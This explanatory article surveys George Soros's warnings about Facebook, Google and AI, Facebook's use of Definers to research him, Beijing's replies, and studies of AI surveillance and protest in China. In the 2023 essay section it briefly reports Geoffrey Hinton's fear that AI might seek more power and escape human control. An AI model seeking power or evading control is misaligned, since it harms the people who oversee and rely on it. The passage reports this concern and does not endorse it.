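# Responses to George Soros's warnings about AI and technology companies

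## What Soros warned about, and why his name divides people

George Soros is a Hungarian-American investor and philanthropist. Since 2018 he has warned that large internet companies, and later artificial intelligence, endanger democratic societies and strengthen authoritarian ones. Some responses from companies, governments and commentators addressed his argument, while others focused on Soros himself.

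Soros, born to a Jewish family in Budapest in 1930, made his fortune running a hedge fund. He has given more than $32 billion to the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network he founded. He is also a major donor to the U.S. Democratic Party. FactCheck.org reported in *Democracy PAC/Democracy PAC II* (2022) that he had put $125 million into one super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. He and his son Alex have given roughly $102.8 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Washington Post figures cited in *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). Other donors also give very large sums. By the same figures, donors who favour Republicans gave about three times as much between January and June 2026 as those who favour Democrats ($880 million against $290 million).

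That spending alone would make him unpopular with Republicans, but he also faces an older and uglier hostility. Since the 1990s conspiracy theorists have cast him as the hidden Jewish financier who steers governments, and Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary built an election campaign around him. The University of Vienna's *George Soros* (2025), a blog post on Hungarian populism, treats this as a modern form of the old story about the Rothschild banking family. Pollard's *Targeted by Trump, Soros’ foundation answers with a $30 million bet* (2026) reports that President Trump named Soros when ordering the FBI to crack down on what he called left-wing terrorism, an accusation the foundations deny. Political opposition to Soros can overlap with antisemitism, but the two are different. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, accepts in its briefing on Soros that people on both left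 and right object to his politics, and holds that doing so is antisemitic only when they draw on antisemitic tropes and images.

### The platforms, January 2018

Soros used to give a speech each year at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers political and business leaders. He devoted a large part of his 2018 speech, *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, to Facebook and Google.

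Soros started with the economics of platform companies, which connect users, content and advertisers, and whose services grow more valuable as more people use them. Facebook and Google had grown this way until they controlled over half of all internet advertising revenue, and publishers had to accept whatever terms they offered. The companies described themselves as only distributors of information, which let them avoid paying for content or taking responsibility for it. Soros argued that a near-monopoly distributor is a public utility and that governments should regulate it as one to preserve competition, innovation and open access. He thought American competition law was poorly suited to this because it defines harm by the prices customers pay, and most of these services are free. He preferred European law, which prohibits the abuse of monopoly power regardless of how a company gained it.

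Soros also said that social media companies manipulate their users' attention for commercial ends and deliberately engineer addiction, much as casinos do. He feared that people who grow up this way would lose what John Stuart Mill called "the freedom of mind" and become easy to manipulate politically. He said this danger had already played an important role in the 2016 US presidential election. He cited no study for any of these claims, so the speech does not show that they are true.

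Soros then warned that there "could be an alliance" between authoritarian states and data-rich platform companies, joining corporate surveillance to state surveillance. This warning connects his criticism of the platforms to his later speeches. He expected such alliances first in Russia and China, and thought American companies were already tempted to compromise themselves to enter those markets. He hardly mentioned AI, except as a new line of business, such as driverless cars, that the big platforms would dominate.

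He also said the platforms' "days are numbered", predicting that regulation and taxation would undo them and that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, would be their nemesis. He predicted that Facebook would run out of people to sign up in less than three years, extrapolating from only two intervals: Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion users and half that time to reach its second.

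### AI and the closed society, 2019 to 2022

A year later, Soros (2019) opened *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* by quoting his earlier speech, but the quotation differs from the original. The 2018 text raises an alliance only as a possibility ("could be"), while the 2019 quotation says that one "is emerging".

Soros's new subject was governments' use of AI. He called tools such as mass surveillance and automated scoring of citizens "instruments of control". His main example was China's social credit system, a set of programmes that record the conduct of people and companies and reward or punish it. He predicted that China would combine all the available information about each person in one central database, and that algorithms would then judge whether that person threatened the one-party state. He acknowledged that the system was not yet fully operational and that some Chinese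 people found it attractive.

All of this rests on a distinction Soros took up under the influence of the philosopher Karl Popper, his mentor at the London School of Economics. For Soros, the state's job in an open society is to defend individual freedom, while the individual's job in a closed society is to serve the rulers' interests. In 2019 he also contrasted the rule of law with rule by one person. The distinction concerns states, while his 2018 complaint was mostly about companies, which is why the alliance he feared between the two mattered so much to him.

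In 2019, Soros argued that AI favours authoritarian societies over open ones for two reasons. First, it gives rulers useful tools for watching and sorting their subjects, and these tools threaten the freedom that an open society exists to protect. Second, open societies need to regulate the companies that make such tools, while an authoritarian government can declare them national champions and back them. The second reason is more concrete, though it rests on the assumption that regulation hampers a company more than state control does.

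From this he concluded that Xi Jinping was the most dangerous opponent of open societies, because China was the wealthiest and strongest authoritarian state and the most advanced in AI. He distinguished Xi from the Chinese people, whom he called the main source of hope. He said the United States should stop fighting a trade war with practically the whole world, concentrate on China, and crack down on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, before they came to dominate 5G networks. If Xi and Trump both left power, he could imagine the two countries reaching something like the United Nations treaty that followed the Second World War.

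Soros was still warning about Facebook in January 2020, when he suggested at Davos that the company might help to re-elect Trump, as Chappatta (2022) recalled in *George Soros warns ‘civilization may not survive’ Putin’s war*.

Soros (2022) put his warning more compactly in *Remarks Delivered at the 2022 World Economic Forum in Davos*. He granted that AI ought in theory to be politically neutral, since people can use it for good or bad, but said that in practice its effect is "asymmetric" because it is particularly good at producing instruments of control. He had used nearly the same words four months earlier in *George Soros on China* (2022), a talk for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. In both talks he added that Covid-19 had made such instruments more legitimate because they helped governments deal with the virus.

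Soros's concession about neutrality makes his claim one that evidence could settle, but he offered little evidence. To show that AI's effect is lopsided, he would have had to compare what it does for surveillance with what it does for open societies. He never attempted that comparison, although at Hoover he named creative and innovative energy as the great strength of open societies.

In his 2022 speeches, Soros also said that Xi ought to benefit from all this but would fail. He argued that Xi ruled by intimidation, so nobody dared tell him what he did not want to hear, and that this had led to a ruinous zero-Covid policy and a badly handled property crisis. The advantage Soros had in mind was therefore in controlling people, which does not guarantee that a government will run a country well. His forecasts about Xi fared poorly. He thought Xi might be denied a third term, which Xi secured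 that October, and he said Xi would never reverse zero-Covid, which China abandoned in December.

### The 2023 essay

Soros was 92 when he published his fullest statement on AI. Soros (2023), in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, ranked AI as the main source of the world's overlapping crises, ahead of climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The argument about regulation goes like this:

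1. AI needs regulation. Soros agreed with the experts who said so.
2. The rules must be enforceable everywhere, because the incentive to cheat is too great and whoever evades them gains an unfair advantage.
3. Global rules are unattainable, because open and closed societies are in conflict and disagree radically about what to regulate and why.
4. So he does not know how AI can be stopped, and he thinks nobody else does either.

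Step 2 is plausible for rules that slow developers down, since a rival who ignores them gets ahead. It is much less plausible for rules against the harm Soros worried about most, because a democracy that bans its police from using mass facial recognition protects its citizens whether or not China does the same.

Step 3 is hard to reconcile with his other statements. In 2018 he wanted China embedded in the institutions of global governance. By 2019 he had given up on that but could still imagine an eventual treaty. Even in the 2023 essay he hoped that a Russian defeat and calmer relations between Washington and Beijing might let world leaders turn to climate change, where countries can also cheat. He did not explain why the same changes could do nothing for AI. Step 4 shifts from regulating AI to stopping it. Governments might well fail to stop AI but still regulate much of what people do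 with it.

The alarm in Soros's essay came partly from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google to speak openly about the risks of AI. Soros quoted Hinton's estimate that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, and his fear that it would discover that more power helps it achieve its goals. This "made a big impression on me", Soros wrote, and it reminded him of Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot make it stop. But Hinton fears machines that escape everyone's control, including that of dictators, while Soros fears machines that dictators can control. Soros presented both fears without connecting them, and his conclusion that AI helps closed societies and is a "mortal threat" to open ones comes from his own speeches of 2019 and 2022.

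Soros also objected to AI on philosophical grounds. He had long relied on reality for moral guidance, and he wrote that AI has nothing to do with reality and creates its own. He described himself as almost instinctively against it. He expected AI-made disinformation and deepfakes to play a dangerous part in the 2024 elections in the United States and probably Britain, and admitted that he had no answer.

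### Forecasts, values and proposals

Soros tended to mix different kinds of claims, often within one sentence, and his critics responded to different ones. The table separates the main kinds.

| Year | Predictions and claims of fact | Judgements of value | Policy proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The American platforms will lose their global dominance; they may ally with authoritarian states | Manipulating people's attention wrongs them, even if the service is free | Regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities |
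| 2019 | AI gives authoritarian governments a built-in advantage; China will judge its citizens from one central database | The social credit system is abhorrent | Crack down on Huawei and ZTE; regulate companies that make instruments of control |
| 2022 | AI's effect is one-sided in practice; Xi will fail all the same | Open societies are worth defending | None specific to AI |
| 2023 | Global AI rules are unattainable; AI will play a dangerous part in the 2024 elections | AI is objectionable because it has nothing to do with reality | Make AI rules enforceable worldwide |

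Evidence about how Chinese local governments keep their records is relevant to Soros's 2019 prediction but not to the value judgement he made alongside it. Similarly, someone could accept everything he said about Facebook's market power and still think public-utility regulation is a bad remedy. A few of his phrases combine a factual claim with a value judgement. "Most dangerous opponent" is partly an estimate of what China can do and partly a statement of whose side Soros is on, so a reply that disputes only the estimate doesn't address the second part.

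### Since June 2023

Soros appears to have published nothing new on AI since that essay. It was still the latest entry in the *Essays* list on his website in July 2026. In April 2025, it was also the latest of the 119 commentaries on the *George Soros* page of Project Syndicate, which first ran it. Both lists might leave out interviews and passing remarks.

*Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, an undated announcement, describes how George Soros's Open Society Foundations joined nine other philanthropies in an effort to make AI serve the public interest. But Alex Soros has led the foundations since late 2022, so their grants are poor evidence of what his father now thinks. The June 2023 essay is still the best source for George Soros's own view of AI.

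## How Facebook and Google responded to the 2018 speech

Neither company answered Soros's argument when he made it on January 25, 2018. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook and Google are doomed, billionaire George Soros says* reported that Google declined to comment and Facebook did not immediately reply, while Business Insider's *George Soros calls Facebook and Google a 'menace' to society* reported that Facebook declined and Google did not reply. Both companies had already said they were open to more government oversight of their advertising, and a week before the speech Facebook had admitted in a blog post that social media can sometimes harm democracy. Neither had conceded anything on monopoly, which was the core of Soros's case.

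Google seems to have left it there. Facebook did not, and its response became a scandal ten months later.

### Sandberg's email

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, was in Davos that week but missed the speech. Within days she emailed senior communications and policy executives to ask why Soros had attacked the company and whether he stood to gain financially. The New York Times reported the email in November 2018, citing three unnamed people, in an article republished by WRAL as *Sheryl Sandberg Is Said to Have Asked Facebook Staff to Research George Soros*. Facebook then confirmed that she had asked whether Soros had shorted its stock, and said its staff had begun looking into his trading before she wrote.

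Shorting a stock means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. An investor who had shorted Facebook and then denounced it at Davos might have profited from his own speech. Given Soros's career, it was reasonable for a company to ask whether he had done this.

### Definers and Freedom from Facebook

Facebook gave the work to Definers Public Affairs, a Washington consultancy founded by veterans of Republican presidential campaigns. It had hired the firm in 2017, at first to monitor press coverage. Tim Miller, who ran the firm's Silicon Valley office, urged technology companies to take up opposition research, the campaign practice of gathering information about a critic or rival, often to pass to reporters. *Delay, Deny and Deflect* (Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues, 2018), the New York Times investigation that revealed all this, also described Facebook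 trying to turn criticism towards its competitors. In June 2018 the company tested messages for lawmakers arguing that Google, which Soros had attacked alongside Facebook, had made similar deals to share user data.

Definers researched Soros first after the speech, when it searched public information for a financial motive, and again while looking into Freedom from Facebook, a campaign that wanted regulators to break up Facebook. *What to Know About 'Freedom From Facebook'* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the campaign launched on May 21 with a six-figure advertising budget and backing from progressive groups such as Demand Progress and MoveOn. Business Insider's *Meet the campaigners who say they will stop at nothing* explained that the coalition had grown out of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration.

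At a congressional hearing in July, the coalition's protesters held up signs showing Zuckerberg and Sandberg, who are both Jewish, as the two heads of an octopus wrapped around the globe. A Facebook official alerted the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, which called the image a classic antisemitic trope. Eddie Vale, who led the protest, said he had meant to evoke old cartoons of the Standard Oil monopoly. About a month later, according to Frenkel and colleagues, Definers was giving reporters a document that presented Soros as the unacknowledged force behind the movement against Facebook. People at Facebook evidently recognised the trope of hidden Jewish control when protesters aimed it at their own bosses, which makes their consultants' carelessness with Soros harder to excuse.

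BuzzFeed News published the document in *This Document Is Some Of The Research Facebook Commissioned On George Soros* (2018) and judged it "largely innocuous". It consisted of headlines and excerpts from news stories and blogs, filed under labels such as "GEORGE SOROS CONNECTION". Its main claim was that at least four groups in the coalition "receive funding or are aligned with" Soros. That wording is ambiguous, because a group can agree with Soros about Facebook without having received money from him. Definers may have pushed the Soros connection harder in conversation. Fleishman (2018) recounted in *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network’s Opponents* that Joe Simonson, a reporter at the conservative Daily Caller, said the firm's PR man "did keep bringing up Soros".

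Definers had pointed reporters to Soros, but Axios' *Scoop* (2018) identified the campaign's initial donor as David Magerman, formerly of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, who had given $425,000. By comparison, Facebook spent about $11.5 million on federal lobbying in 2017. As far as Magerman knew, he was the only donor in the early stages. He said he held no short position in Facebook and wanted people to understand that they gave up their private data in exchange for using it.

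Soros's Open Society Foundations did fund the Open Markets Institute and had supported Color of Change, a racial justice group in the coalition. The foundations denied funding Freedom from Facebook or any campaign against the company. Fleishman noted that Color of Change also received money from a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. A reporter using Definers' method could therefore have linked the campaign to Facebook as well.

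### The exposure in November 2018

The Times published its investigation on November 14, and Facebook dropped Definers that night. Zuckerberg told reporters the next day that he had first learned of the firm's work from the article. "I got on the phone with our team", he said, as quoted in CNN's *Outgoing Facebook exec takes the fall for targeting George Soros*.

Facebook also defended what Definers had done. In a statement quoted in *George Soros' foundation blasts "Facebook’s smear campaign"* (Kates, 2018), the company said it had wanted to show that Freedom from Facebook was "supported by a well-known critic of our company" rather than a spontaneous grassroots campaign. That claim went beyond the evidence, which showed only that Soros's foundations had supported some of the member groups.

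Patrick Gaspard, then president of the Open Society Foundations, wrote to Sandberg at once. His letter appears in full in Axios' *George Soros' foundations blast Facebook as threat to democracy* (2018). He accused Facebook of stirring up hostility toward Soros, who had received death threats and a pipe bomb at his home, and said much of the antisemitic material about him spread on Facebook. He also argued that the company was trying to distract people from the original complaint, its failure to control hate and misinformation. Gaspard overreached in writing that Facebook had acted at Sandberg's direction, because the Times had not shown that she ordered Definers' work on Soros.

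Michael Vachon, an adviser to Soros, wrote to friends and colleagues asking what else Facebook was up to. BuzzFeed News reported that he wanted the company to hire an outside expert to investigate its lobbying and PR work and to publish the results. Facebook instead asked Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who had just joined as its head of global affairs, to review its work with communications consultants.

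Elliot Schrage, Facebook's outgoing head of communications and policy, gave the company's fullest defence in a staff memo that it published on November 21 as *Elliot Schrage on Definers*. He took responsibility for hiring Definers and confirmed that Facebook had asked the firm to research Soros. Schrage wrote that the company had not heard such criticism from Soros before and wanted to know whether he had a financial motive. He thought it would be "irresponsible and unprofessional" not to understand critics' backgrounds and possible conflicts of interest. He claimed only that Soros was funding several of the coalition's members, which was more careful than what the company had said the week before.

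Schrage's defence justifies the research into Soros better than it justifies passing his name to reporters. A company can check whether a critic has a conflict of interest without telling anybody, but giving his name to reporters is an attempt to change what the public thinks of him. Schrage's only justification for doing so was that Facebook wanted to show the campaign wasn't spontaneous. He did not discuss what it meant to use Soros's name this way, given the conspiracy theories about him.

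Schrage also wrote that Soros had called Facebook a "menace to society", in quotation marks, but the phrase is not in the speech as Soros published it. Soros said that the internet monopolies had neither the will nor the inclination to protect society from the consequences of their actions. "That turns them into a menace", he continued, and regulators would have to step in. Journalists had mostly quoted only the word "menace". Facebook's version is close enough as a paraphrase, but it omits Soros's reason and his remedy. Without them, the remark sounds like a personal insult, and people more naturally question someone's motives for an insult than for an argument about regulation.

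Sandberg added a note below the memo. She wrote that she had not remembered a firm called Definers, but that a check had found some of its work in materials presented to her and mentions of it in a few emails she received. She said it was "never anyone's intention to play into an anti-Semitic narrative" and that, as a Jew, she found the idea abhorrent. There is no good reason to doubt her about intent, but her note does not resolve Gaspard's complaint, which was also about the effect of spreading such stories.

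Gaspard was unmoved and called for congressional oversight. He tweeted that Facebook had admitted telling Definers to "target and smear" Soros, but Schrage had admitted only to the targeting.

### The board's letter

The Times reported Sandberg's January email on November 29, eight days after she had left it out of her note. Gaspard wrote to Facebook's board on December 4 that Sandberg had not spoken "in good faith" when she told him she knew nothing of Definers' work on Soros. Gizmodo's *Sheryl Sandberg’s Request for Info on George Soros Was ‘Entirely Appropriate’* described how her account had changed. Stampler (2018) wrote in *Facebook’s Board Wrote Soros’ Foundation A Letter Fully Supporting Sheryl Sandberg* that Sandberg had also left a phone message for Soros, who did not reply. A source said this was because he was travelling.

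Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, replied for the board the next day. Pulse Ghana's *Facebook's board backs COO Sheryl Sandberg* (2018) has the full text. Stretch repeated the "menace to society" quotation, called Sandberg's question "entirely appropriate given her role as COO", and insisted that she had told Gaspard the truth. That could be true, since she might have asked about a short position without knowing who was doing the research. But her first public explanation had omitted the email, so Gaspard had grounds for suspicion.

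Stretch replied briefly to the wider criticism. He listed Facebook's spending on election integrity and its efforts against hate speech, and pointed out that the Open Society Foundations and their grantees used Facebook's "free services" to promote their own causes. This shows that the platform has value for open societies, but it doesn't rebut Soros's argument that a monopoly can do harm even when its services are free. Sandberg had come closer to answering him that June, without naming him, when she warned state attorneys general in private that heavy-handed regulation would only disadvantage Facebook's smaller competitors. That is a serious objection to his proposal, and Facebook would have done better to make it in January.

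### Was there a short position?

Facebook never reported finding that Soros had a short position in its stock. Neither Schrage nor Stretch mentioned one, although finding one would have been the best justification for the research. The holdings that became public were bets that the stock would rise. Bloomberg (2018) reported that Soros Fund Management, his family office, owned 159,200 Facebook shares in mid-2018, worth about $31 million, and sold them all in the third quarter.

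This does not prove that Soros never shorted the stock. As Fox News pointed out, the quarterly filings required of large American investors leave out short positions, and a fund can own shares while also betting against them. Schrage said Definers had used public information, so its search might well have missed any short position. The suspicion remains unsupported, and that research could have done little to settle it.

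### Who agreed with Soros, and who had his money

The warmest praise for the speech came from Roger McNamee, who had helped to write it. McNamee, an early Facebook investor who became one of its harshest critics, recalled in his book *Zucked* that the speech "was already great when I first saw it" and that he and Soros then spent more than four hours editing it line by line. Axios' *"Zucked" book takes aim at Facebook* (2019) reported this, and also that McNamee still held Facebook shares, which gave him a financial reason to keep quiet. But he had been working with the Open Markets Institute, according to Quartz, so he belonged to the same circle as some of Soros's grantees.

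Facebook treated McNamee much as it treated Soros. A spokesperson said McNamee had not been involved with the company for a decade, and Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth asked on Twitter who the fuck he was. That is a fair reply to McNamee's claims to inside knowledge, but it is irrelevant to whether Facebook had too much power.

Laleh Ispahani, an official at the Open Society Foundations, said the speech reflected rising concern about a handful of giant platforms. Axios' *George Soros may invest more in fighting Big Tech* (2018) reported that the foundations were "certainly examining new ways" to tackle the platforms' power. Ispahani's support is unsurprising, since she worked for Soros's organisation.

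The Open Markets Institute is the clearest example of an advocacy group with Soros funding. Its policy director, Matt Stoller, told BuzzFeed News that the funding was already public knowledge, and said he knew of no Soros money for Freedom from Facebook. His colleague Sarah Miller, who helped run the coalition, had earlier refused to name its donors because, she said, Facebook spent heavily on going after its critics. Her fear turned out to be reasonable, but her silence also made it easier for Definers to suggest who the donors were. After the exposure, she told Heath, a reporter at Cheddar, that she expected lawmakers in both parties to try to rein Facebook in.

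Others reached similar views without any reported money from Soros. *George Soros calls Facebook and Google a 'menace'* (White, 2018) noted that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had said days before the speech that Facebook should be regulated like tobacco because it is addictive. In October 2017, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner had introduced a bill on disclosing political advertisers, which Facebook endorsed in April 2018. A commentary in Fair Observer called Soros a market manipulator but credited him with identifying the platforms' real offence, the capture of people's attention.

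### What a motive would have shown

If Facebook had found that Soros held a large short position, he would have had a reason to exaggerate and should have disclosed it. The position would have mattered more for some of his claims than for others. Anyone could check his figure for the platforms' advertising revenue, or his account of American competition law, without knowing anything about his investments. But he gave no support for his claims about addiction and the 2016 election, so anyone who had taken his word for them would have had good reason to reconsider after learning of the position.

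Even there, a short position would have been ambiguous. Investors usually short a company because they expect it to do badly, and Soros was openly predicting the platforms' decline. The position might have shown that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, and it could have raised the separate question of whether he had behaved properly.

Facebook's argument about grants was better, up to a point. If a campaign presents itself as spontaneous, its funding is direct evidence about that claim. Freedom from Facebook came out of a Washington think tank, with a political consultant and a large donation from a former hedge fund executive, so Facebook was right to doubt that it was spontaneous. A reporter describing a broad movement should also want to know whether its groups share a donor, because they may not have formed their judgements independently.

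A general grant to Color of Change is weak evidence that Soros was behind the campaign or decided the group's view of Facebook, because foundations tend to fund groups that already agree with them. Definers' document contained no stronger evidence, such as a grant earmarked for the campaign, instructions from Soros's staff, or a change in the group's position after it received the money. Even if Soros had paid for the whole campaign, regulators would still have had to examine Facebook itself to decide whether it was too powerful.

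The argument also applies to Facebook, which had far more money at stake in its own regulation than Soros did. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a claim, there would be even more reason to dismiss Facebook's denials.

### The 2020 round

Soros attacked Facebook again at a Davos dinner in January 2020. He said that "an informal mutual assistance operation or agreement" was developing between the company and President Trump, in which Facebook would help Trump win re-election and Trump would defend Facebook against regulators and the media. Business Insider reported that he offered no evidence at the time. A Facebook spokesperson told the outlet, "This is just plain wrong."

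Soros (2020) set out his evidence in *Mark Zuckerberg Should Not Be in Control of Facebook*, published in the New York Times on January 31. He pointed out that Facebook staff had worked inside Trump's 2016 campaign to improve its advertising, and that the campaign's digital director credited Facebook with giving Trump the edge. Zuckerberg had met Trump in the Oval Office in September 2019, and Facebook had decided not to fact-check candidates' ads, a decision Trump seemed happy with.

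None of this establishes an agreement. Soros noted that Facebook had also offered staff to Hillary Clinton's campaign, which declined, and this suggests that the company was courting big advertisers more than picking a side. He admitted that nobody outside the Oval Office meeting knew what Trump and Zuckerberg had said. By the time of the op-ed, he had also shifted to the weaker claim that their interests were aligned, because Trump wanted to win elections and Zuckerberg wanted to make money. That is more plausible, but it doesn't imply that they had an arrangement.

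His remedy had also changed. In 2018 he wanted governments to treat Facebook as a public utility open to everyone. Now he called it a publisher that should be responsible for what appears on its site. The two ideas are in tension, because a utility has to serve everyone while a publisher chooses what to print. He ended by saying that Zuckerberg and Sandberg should not be left in control "one way or another", and repeated the demand in a letter to the Financial Times in February, as The Next Web (2020) reported. He did not explain how anyone would remove Zuckerberg, who held about 60 percent of the voting shares in 2018.

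This time Facebook answered on the record the same day. "While we respect Mr. Soros' right to voice his opinion, he's wrong," a spokesperson told Fox News. The spokesperson said the idea that Facebook was aligned with any one politician or party "runs counter to our values and the facts." The company cited its spending on safety and on fighting foreign interference and misinformation. It did not mention Soros's investments or grants, and it did not address the embedded staff, the Oval Office meeting or the policy on political advertisements. Trump lost the election that November, so the outcome Soros feared did not happen, but the loss does not rule out an effort by Facebook to help Trump.

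## How Beijing, the press and researchers answered the claim that AI favours authoritarian rule

China's government replied within a day to the speech Soros gave at Davos on January 24, 2019. Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called his remarks about Xi "meaningless and not worth refuting", Reuters reported. She said she hoped "the relevant American" would correct his attitude and take an objective view of China's development.

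Hua added that it was clear who was "opening doors and building roads" and who was closing doors and building walls. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President 'Most Dangerous Enemy' of Free Societies* took the walls as a dig at Trump's planned border wall with Mexico. A dig at Trump is a weak reply to Soros, who in the same speech had criticised Trump for fighting a trade war with practically everyone.

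Hua's mention of roads was a reply of sorts to Soros's criticism of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. According to a commentary in Asia Times (2019), he said that the initiative served China's interests, that many of its projects were uneconomic and that foreign officials had often taken bribes to accept them. Mentioning roads did not address what he said about surveillance, and neither Reuters nor Radio Free Asia quoted Hua on facial recognition or social credit. This was a missed opportunity, because his account of social credit was open to serious objections.

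### Chinese state media in 2021

The harshest Chinese attack on Soros had little to do with AI. On September 4, 2021, the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, called him a "global economic terrorist". Asia Times reported that the commentary accused him, without evidence, of financing the jailed Hong Kong newspaper owner Jimmy Lai to support the city's 2019 protests. The commentator also claimed that Soros had turned against China because he regretted selling his shares in companies such as Baidu, and called him "the son of Satan". The piece seems to have come closest to discussing surveillance when it complained that his foundations funded Human Rights Watch, which it accused of spreading "rumors" about Xinjiang, among other things.

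Asia Times thought the real provocation for the Global Times attack was Soros's criticism of Xi's crackdown on private business and of BlackRock, an American asset manager that was launching a fund in China. The timing fits for the crackdown, which Soros had written about in the Financial Times on August 30. But the Wall Street Journal published his article calling BlackRock's investment a "tragic mistake" two days after the attack, so that article can't have prompted it.

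Global Times also answered that article in *BlackRock, other US firms' success in Chinese market overshadows China bashers* (2021), which pointed out that BlackRock's fund had raised 6.68 billion yuan, about $1 billion, within days. Those sales showed that Chinese savers were willing to buy the fund, whereas Soros had predicted that they would lose money on it. The Global Times piece, which never mentions AI, also quoted an unnamed former bank executive as saying that Soros was "already too old".

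Chinese hostility to Soros began long before his warnings about AI. He bet against the Hong Kong dollar in 1997 and 1998, for which the local press nicknamed him the "financial crocodile", and in January 2016 the People's Daily warned him that a war on the Chinese currency could not succeed. His trading is a good reason to check what he says about Chinese markets, but it has almost no bearing on whether facial recognition helps the police break up protests.

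### A divided press

European and Russian newspapers and agencies disagreed about the 2019 speech. The Swedish daily Dagens Nyheter agreed with Soros, while the Belgian daily La Libre Belgique considered Hua's answer effective. Judged only as rhetoric, it may well have been effective diplomacy, since she made Soros look like a crank without having to discuss Chinese policing.

RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, attacked Soros's motives by calling him a speculator and pointed to surveillance in the West. The point about surveillance answers his argument better than anything Hua said, even if the agency had its own reasons for making it. If democracies use the same tools in the same way, it is harder to maintain that AI favours one kind of government.

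Some recent evidence supports RIA Novosti's point. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and police platforms in China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. Examples include police use of data that the state had gathered for other purposes, and human reviewers who fail to provide real oversight.

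However, Sania and colleagues chose systems that were already known for surveillance, policing or control of information, and they set aside differences in scale and impact. Their work shows that democracies can use AI in these ways, but not that they do so as much as authoritarian states or that their citizens have as little recourse. The finding is also consistent with Soros's 2018 warning about surveillance by American companies. If AI makes democratic governments behave more like authoritarian ones, his claim that it threatens open societies looks stronger, and only his claim that it especially benefits closed societies looks weaker.

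### What social credit was

When Soros predicted that China would judge its citizens from one central database, the parts of the social credit system already in use were more modest. Radio Free Asia mentioned bans on train and air travel for people who had defaulted on court judgments. Some experts told Reuters that the system was at an early stage and could help with problems such as fraud and food safety.

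Jeremy Daum, who runs the China Law Translate blog, had summarised the underlying laws and regulations in December 2017. He described a plan for "integrating and mobilizing" people's financial, school, medical and shopping records, with the party-state controlling access. The ambition Soros described was therefore real, but combining records is some way short of using an algorithm to grade political loyalty. Daum has since become a prominent critic of the popular belief that China gives every citizen a score. The government's 2020 target date passed without a national score for individuals.

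In September 2018, four months before Soros spoke, the European Parliament had made a narrower complaint, objecting to the public naming and shaming of people on blacklists. Chinese authorities were already doing this, and the objection is serious even if nobody ever builds the central database.

A system much closer to Soros's description did exist in Xinjiang, where the police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes surveillance of the region's Uyghur population that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores. Soros was right that a government could use algorithms to pick out people it considered dangerous, but he attributed this to the wrong programme and extended it to the whole country. He was not alone in this, as Sania and colleagues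 still described social credit in 2026 as a system of "behavioral scoring".

### Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

Few AI researchers seem to have answered Soros by name. Arthur Ding, an academic at the Institute of International Relations at Taiwan's National Chengchi University, did respond to the speech. He told Radio Free Asia that China does use a lot of technology for social control, and attributed Soros's concern to the difference between the Chinese and Western political systems, which leaves open whether Soros was right.

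The useful evidence comes from economists and political scientists pursuing their own questions. Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems with counties that acquired them at other times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. Xu argues that a dictator who can identify his opponents can repress them individually, so he has less need to keep the whole population content. The study concerns digital surveillance in general, not AI in particular.

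In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of unrest with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Their data included 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million procurement contracts, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. They first showed that unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

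Police buy facial recognition where people protest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. Some weather conditions make protest more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and local officials cannot control the weather. The researchers could therefore test whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

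Police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of police AI reduced this increase by about 0.23, or a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone had no noticeable effect. AI bought by agencies other than the police had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments buying modern technology.

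The basic estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it becomes somewhat stronger when Beraja and colleagues control for local income, population and government revenue. The unrest data also come from news reports, which China censors. The researchers got similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently, so censorship probably does not explain the finding.

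They also found support for Soros's second reason for thinking AI favours authoritarian governments, which was that these governments can back their technology companies. Firms that won a first police contract in an area with recent unrest produced about ten more software products (49 percent) over the next two years. These included commercial products, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Soros had talked about national champions in general terms, while the study suggests a more specific mechanism in which repression creates demand for a technology and the sales help its makers improve it.

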